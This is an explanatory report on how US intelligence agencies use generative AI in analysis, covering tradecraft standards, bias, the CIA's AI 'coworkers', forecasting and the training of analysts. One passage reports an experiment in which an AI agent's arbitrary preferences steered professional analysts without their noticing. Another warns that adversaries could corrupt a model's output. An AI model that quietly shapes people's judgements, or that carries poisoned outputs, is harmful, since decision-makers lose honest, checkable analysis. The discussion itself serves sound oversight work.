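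McMahon also applies the directive's standards on separating facts from judgements and on alternatives to an AI tool. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopped. If the tool summarised this as "drove evasively", it would replace an observation with an interpretation. To meet the standard, it would have to state what the team saw, cite the report, and separately explain why such driving might indicate an attempt to escape surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

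Repeatability is harder. McMahon wants analysts to be able to recreate a tool's findings, but a US Air Force intelligence unit points out in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* that identical inputs can produce different outputs. An agency could save the prompt, the model version, the documents and the original output, so that investigators could at least see what the analyst saw. A stronger test would be whether a second analyst, given only the cited evidence, could follow the argument to the same judgement. The same test would apply to work written without AI, since human analysts do not produce identical drafts either.

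For audits, Pfaff recommends that agencies mark which parts AI contributed, record the prompts, keep logs and review cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. McMahon warns that such disclosure could be incomplete because analysts may not know that AI has already sorted or processed the data they receive. The records would therefore have to start before the data reaches analysts. They could also discourage analysts from overruling the model, as Salinas and Gioe feared for commanders, unless reviewers examined the bad advice analysts accepted as closely as the good advice they rejected.

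McMahon also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how agencies would use AI in a crisis and another works out how that use could cause an intelligence failure.

### Can AI reduce bias?

The best argument for using AI in analysis is that it might help people notice biases they already have. Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Israeli intelligence believed Egypt and Syria would attack only together, and only once they had both defences against Israel's air force and missiles that could threaten Israel. Analysts fitted incoming reports to this theory, and the attack surprised them. Cooper, a US Army intelligence officer, thinks generative AI could help identify flaws and inconsistencies in an assessment, and find links in the data that a person would miss.

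AI also makes it easier to keep testing a theory. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that models update predictions continuously as raw data arrives, while analysts set the questions, examine the sources and decide how much weight to give each kind of event. In 1973, such a system might have shown the evidence for an attack accumulating, unless analysts had weighted that evidence according to the theory they already held.

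Cooper himself gives the main reply, that a model trained on an agency's past assessments will learn their biases and may amplify them. A model trained on Israeli assessments from before the war would probably have repeated the theory that failed. Using a formal method may not solve the problem either. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) wrote that agencies recommended the analysis of competing hypotheses although nobody had rigorously tested it, and in their experiment it did not make analysts more accurate. An LLM that fills in the method's matrix in seconds may save time without improving accuracy. Gemini and Copilot's high marks for alternatives are also limited evidence, because a well-presented alternative can still be the wrong one to worry about.

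Whether the analyst or the model writes first probably matters more than the method. If the model does, its framing can influence everything the analyst does next. When an analyst writes first and then asks the model for objections, a bad objection wastes a few minutes, but a good one may expose an assumption that colleagues share. The Iran exercise by Coulthart and colleagues worked this way, since the agencies had already written the assessment and GPT-4 only criticised it.

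## Are agencies using AI to assist analysts or to replace them?

Officials at the CIA and the NSA say that AI will assist analysts, and most of the tools they have described in public do only that. But the CIA also wants AI to help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, and expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An agency could keep all its analysts and still give much of their work to AI.

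### The CIA's "coworkers"

Agencies were more cautious two years earlier. According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), managers were banning generative AI or limiting it to narrow uses such as summarising documents, partly because they doubted it could add much to the work of experts. SCSP is a US think tank that wants intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly.

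Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an SCSP event on 9 April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to examine, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timetable.

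Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is fair if an analyst reaches a conclusion and the model improves the wording, but if the model proposes the conclusion and the analyst edits it, the model has done much of the thinking, and the analyst may not notice. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a fictional farming programme with an AI agent's help. The researchers had randomly chosen which of several defensible methods the agent would favour. The analysts followed its preferences on almost every choice, and about half of those surveyed later rated the recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

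Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor describes a report written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cites Politico's description of it as fully autonomous. But SCSP, which hosted the summit, calls the report "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Neither SCSP nor Government Executive says what the report was about or whether an analyst checked it. It could have been anything from a routine digest to a full assessment, so it is weak evidence that AI can replace an analyst.

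John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, spoke mostly about speed in a speech on 30 June. According to the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), buying a major new technology used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He promised to take "smart risks", experiment and correct course along the way. Correcting course works well when mistakes show up quickly, as when a search tool crashes, but a mistaken assessment of another country's intentions might not come to light for years.

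Ratcliffe added that "only people can decide which path to follow". This leaves open how much people would do before deciding. Insurance Journal (2026), which covered the speech, also mentions that under the Pentagon's revised principles for choosing battle targets, AI would initiate an action while people monitor it. Previously, people took the first step. Officials could describe both arrangements as human decision-making.

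### What is already in use

The tools in daily use mostly work on material before an analyst judges it. An opinion piece at The Cipher Brief describes NSA software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant few among millions of intercepted communications. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses LLMs to summarise open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. Software also does much of the monitoring of surveillance video. SCSP mentions another chatbot, ChatDIA, among the tools that technical experts can deploy to military commands in as little as three months.

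NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all commercial AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In September, the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", though this was a plan rather than a measured result, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Kosiba says the aim is to enhance analysts, not replace them, because a model cannot replace their "creative thought process", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

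The time that review takes is a practical reason to expect AI to assist analysts rather than replace them for now. The Cipher Brief piece points out that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate the text and for managers to approve it. If an assessment takes four days to research and draft and six to review, cutting the first part to one day shortens the whole from ten days to seven. Reviewers will fall behind if analysts use the saved time to write more drafts.

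The same piece reports, without examples, that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If that becomes common, agencies will have avoided the delay of human review by giving up the review itself.

### What AI can do, task by task

Search is one of the safest uses. Two retired CIA executives at the SCSP event described software that sorts incoming data and searches by meaning, so that a question about fuel shortages might also turn up a report of idle trucks. The main danger is that the software misses a relevant document, since an analyst can't tell that it's missing from the results. An agency can measure how often this happens by planting relevant documents in a test collection and counting how many the software finds.

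In *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI*, Pfaff (2026) considers AI also suited to translation and to filtering large collections. Most intercepts would otherwise go unread, so even an imperfect translation is useful for deciding which ones deserve a linguist's time. When a conclusion depends on a single phrase, the linguist should still read the original.

LLMs summarize well enough that the CIA uses them on open sources every day, though an accurate summary can still omit an important report. Their drafting is more mixed, since Gemini and Copilot struggled with source quality and uncertainty in the University of New Hampshire comparison. Checking a draft against ICD 203, which Ellis also wants AI to do, is easier because the analyst can immediately see whether a flagged sentence mixes likelihood with confidence.

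There is much less evidence on how well AI weighs sources. The public tests mostly use news articles, but an analyst judging a secret source wants to know how the person got the information, whether their earlier reports were right, and what they hope to gain. Agencies restrict those details even among their own staff. A secure model with access to the whole file could read it faster than any analyst, but outsiders can't know how well it would judge the source. The model would also be a target. Speakers at the SCSP event warned that an adversary could corrupt a model's output, and recommended small models trained on vetted data. Deliberate corruption is worse than an ordinary hallucination because the adversary chooses what the analyst will get wrong.

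For **briefing**, The Cipher Brief piece describes a hypothetical ambassador who has 30 minutes before a meeting, asks an AI system for the latest threat picture, and then tests an assumption against other scenarios. Parts of this already exist. LLMs handle follow-up questions well, but each answer is in effect a new assessment that no analyst has read. Wayne McCool, one of the retired executives, wants analysts to experiment freely but keep unrefined output away from policymakers. A human briefer notices what the policymaker has misunderstood and takes new questions back to the agency.

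### Forecasting

Forecasting contests, which can put the same public questions to people and AI systems, test something that analysts do. "Will Country A's army cross the border by 30 June?" calls for a probability based on incomplete evidence, and ICD 203 asks for the same thing. Contests also keep score, which agencies could do more often. Still, they leave out several parts of the job:

- Someone else has chosen the question, defined its terms and set a date. Analysts often have to work out which question to ask.
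- Forecasters rely on public information. Analysts also have secret reports, which may be better evidence or may be part of a deception.
- The answer has to become public. Whether Putin "aspired" to help Trump win may never be settled in that way.
- A forecaster can win with a number alone, but a policymaker needs the reasons and has to know what would change the estimate.

A good average can also hide a failure to warn. Suppose that 100 questions each ask whether a particular crisis will happen, and five of the crises do. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 5% every time scores

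(95 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.048.

A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so this forecaster looks very good despite giving no useful warning of any of the five crises. A rival who anticipated some of them would score better, but overall rankings are still a poor guide to how a person or an AI system handles rare surprises.

Human analysts find such surprises hard to predict. According to *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, they do well when they extend present trends, but even the most seasoned analyst is "throwing darts" when events break from the norm. An AI system would therefore not have to be good at predicting surprises to match human analysts.

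Estimating how likely something is counts as judgement. If a model could do it as well as analysts, it would be harder to argue that judgement belongs to people and only the preparatory work to machines. Agencies could test whether one can by scoring a model's probabilities alongside their analysts' on classified questions.

### Will human analysis end?

John Galascione, a retired CIA officer who spent his career analysing foreign nuclear weapons programmes, gives the most radical answer. *An Inevitable Future?* (Galascione, 2023) replies to a 2019 article by Joseph Gartin in which analysts kept the same basic job but had better tools. Galascione suspected that this was only an intermediate stage, and proposed a thought experiment: assume that human analysis will end, leave aside when, and work out what agencies should do now. He wrote the paper's first version for an internal edition in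 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

The thought experiment is useful, even though it can't show that its assumption is true, because an agency that plans only for better tools will be unprepared if it turns out to need far fewer analysts. The assumption is also easier to take seriously now than in 2020. But even if a machine could do every task, a president might still want a person to question about the answer and hold responsible for it.

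Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, expect people to stay but their work to change. Grunspan directed the CIA's Digital Futures office, and the other two work on AI and digital strategy there. They propose that teams of officers and AI systems replace the step-by-step intelligence cycle, with collection, analysis and delivery all happening at once. They see this developing in three phases:

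| Phase | What AI does | What officers do |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the foundation | Automates repetitive tasks and processes large datasets | Oversee the systems, verify output and apply it to decisions |
| Collaboration | Combines many kinds of data and adapts as conditions change | Guide hypotheses, plan scenarios and question the output |
| Strategic architecting | Monitors world events and develops strategies | Oversee, set ethical limits and make final decisions |

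The tools the CIA now uses mostly belong to the first phase, and the AI coworkers Ellis describes would begin the second. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas depend heavily on substantial advances in AI. The later phases also raise problems that better technology would not solve. In the second, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which could break ICD 203's rule about separating information from assumptions unless the system clearly labelled everything it had made up. In the third, people would make the final decisions, but AI would autonomously find and exploit chances to influence adversaries. A team that both ran an influence operation and assessed the adversary's response would have an incentive to conclude that the operation had worked.

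In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin defines intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service. An analyst who gives a task to AI is therefore passing on work that someone else has already delegated. A reasonable test of whether to do so is whether the analyst could recognise bad work and would answer for it. Most searches pass this test, but a conclusion drawn from 10,000 documents that nobody has read probably fails.

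Martin's definition also suggests that analysts could be displaced if policymakers delegate to AI directly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that the US intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices unless it changes. An official with a good commercial model and commercial satellite images might stop waiting for the agency's assessment, even if the agency had better secret information.

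### How would junior analysts learn?

Agencies could also replace analysts gradually, without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. New analysts learn partly by reading raw reports, writing a first draft and having a senior colleague critique it. The reading and drafting are the tasks AI can most easily take over. If it does, agencies will eventually run short of people who can tell when it is wrong.

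In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) give the example of a student who uses generative AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The AI's recommendation is clear and logical but would almost certainly fail, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust. An experienced health worker might have asked about refrigerators first. Turekian and colleagues worry that AI makes this kind of judgement more valuable while weakening the system that has produced it.

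According to SCSP, the CIA instead expects AI to free officers from sifting data and leave them more time for critical thinking and mentorship. That could happen, since much junior work, such as reformatting tables, is drudgery that teaches little. But the saved time will go to mentoring only if managers protect it, and they will also be under pressure to produce more. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, warns that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain.

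Agencies could have beginners write their own judgement before seeing the model's, then defend the differences to a mentor. They could also give trainees the reports that were available before a past crisis and have them estimate the probability of an attack. Trainees could learn the outcome that afternoon, while a working analyst might wait years. The cases would have to be unfamiliar, and some would have to be false alarms, or trainees would learn to predict an attack every time. The Cipher Brief earlier proposed that analysts use AI to keep a searchable log of the hypotheses they considered and how they weighed their sources. Beginners could use that log to study how a senior analyst reached a conclusion, instead of seeing only the finished text.

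All of this takes time, and if Galascione is right, some of it will train people for a job that disappears. It still seems sensible, because training too many analysts wastes some salaries, but an agency that trained too few would need many years to replace them. It might also need them suddenly if it lost access to a model. Ellis said in April that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI, after a dispute in which the White House had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. Using several suppliers reduces that risk, but agencies also benefit from having analysts who can do the work when a model is unavailable.
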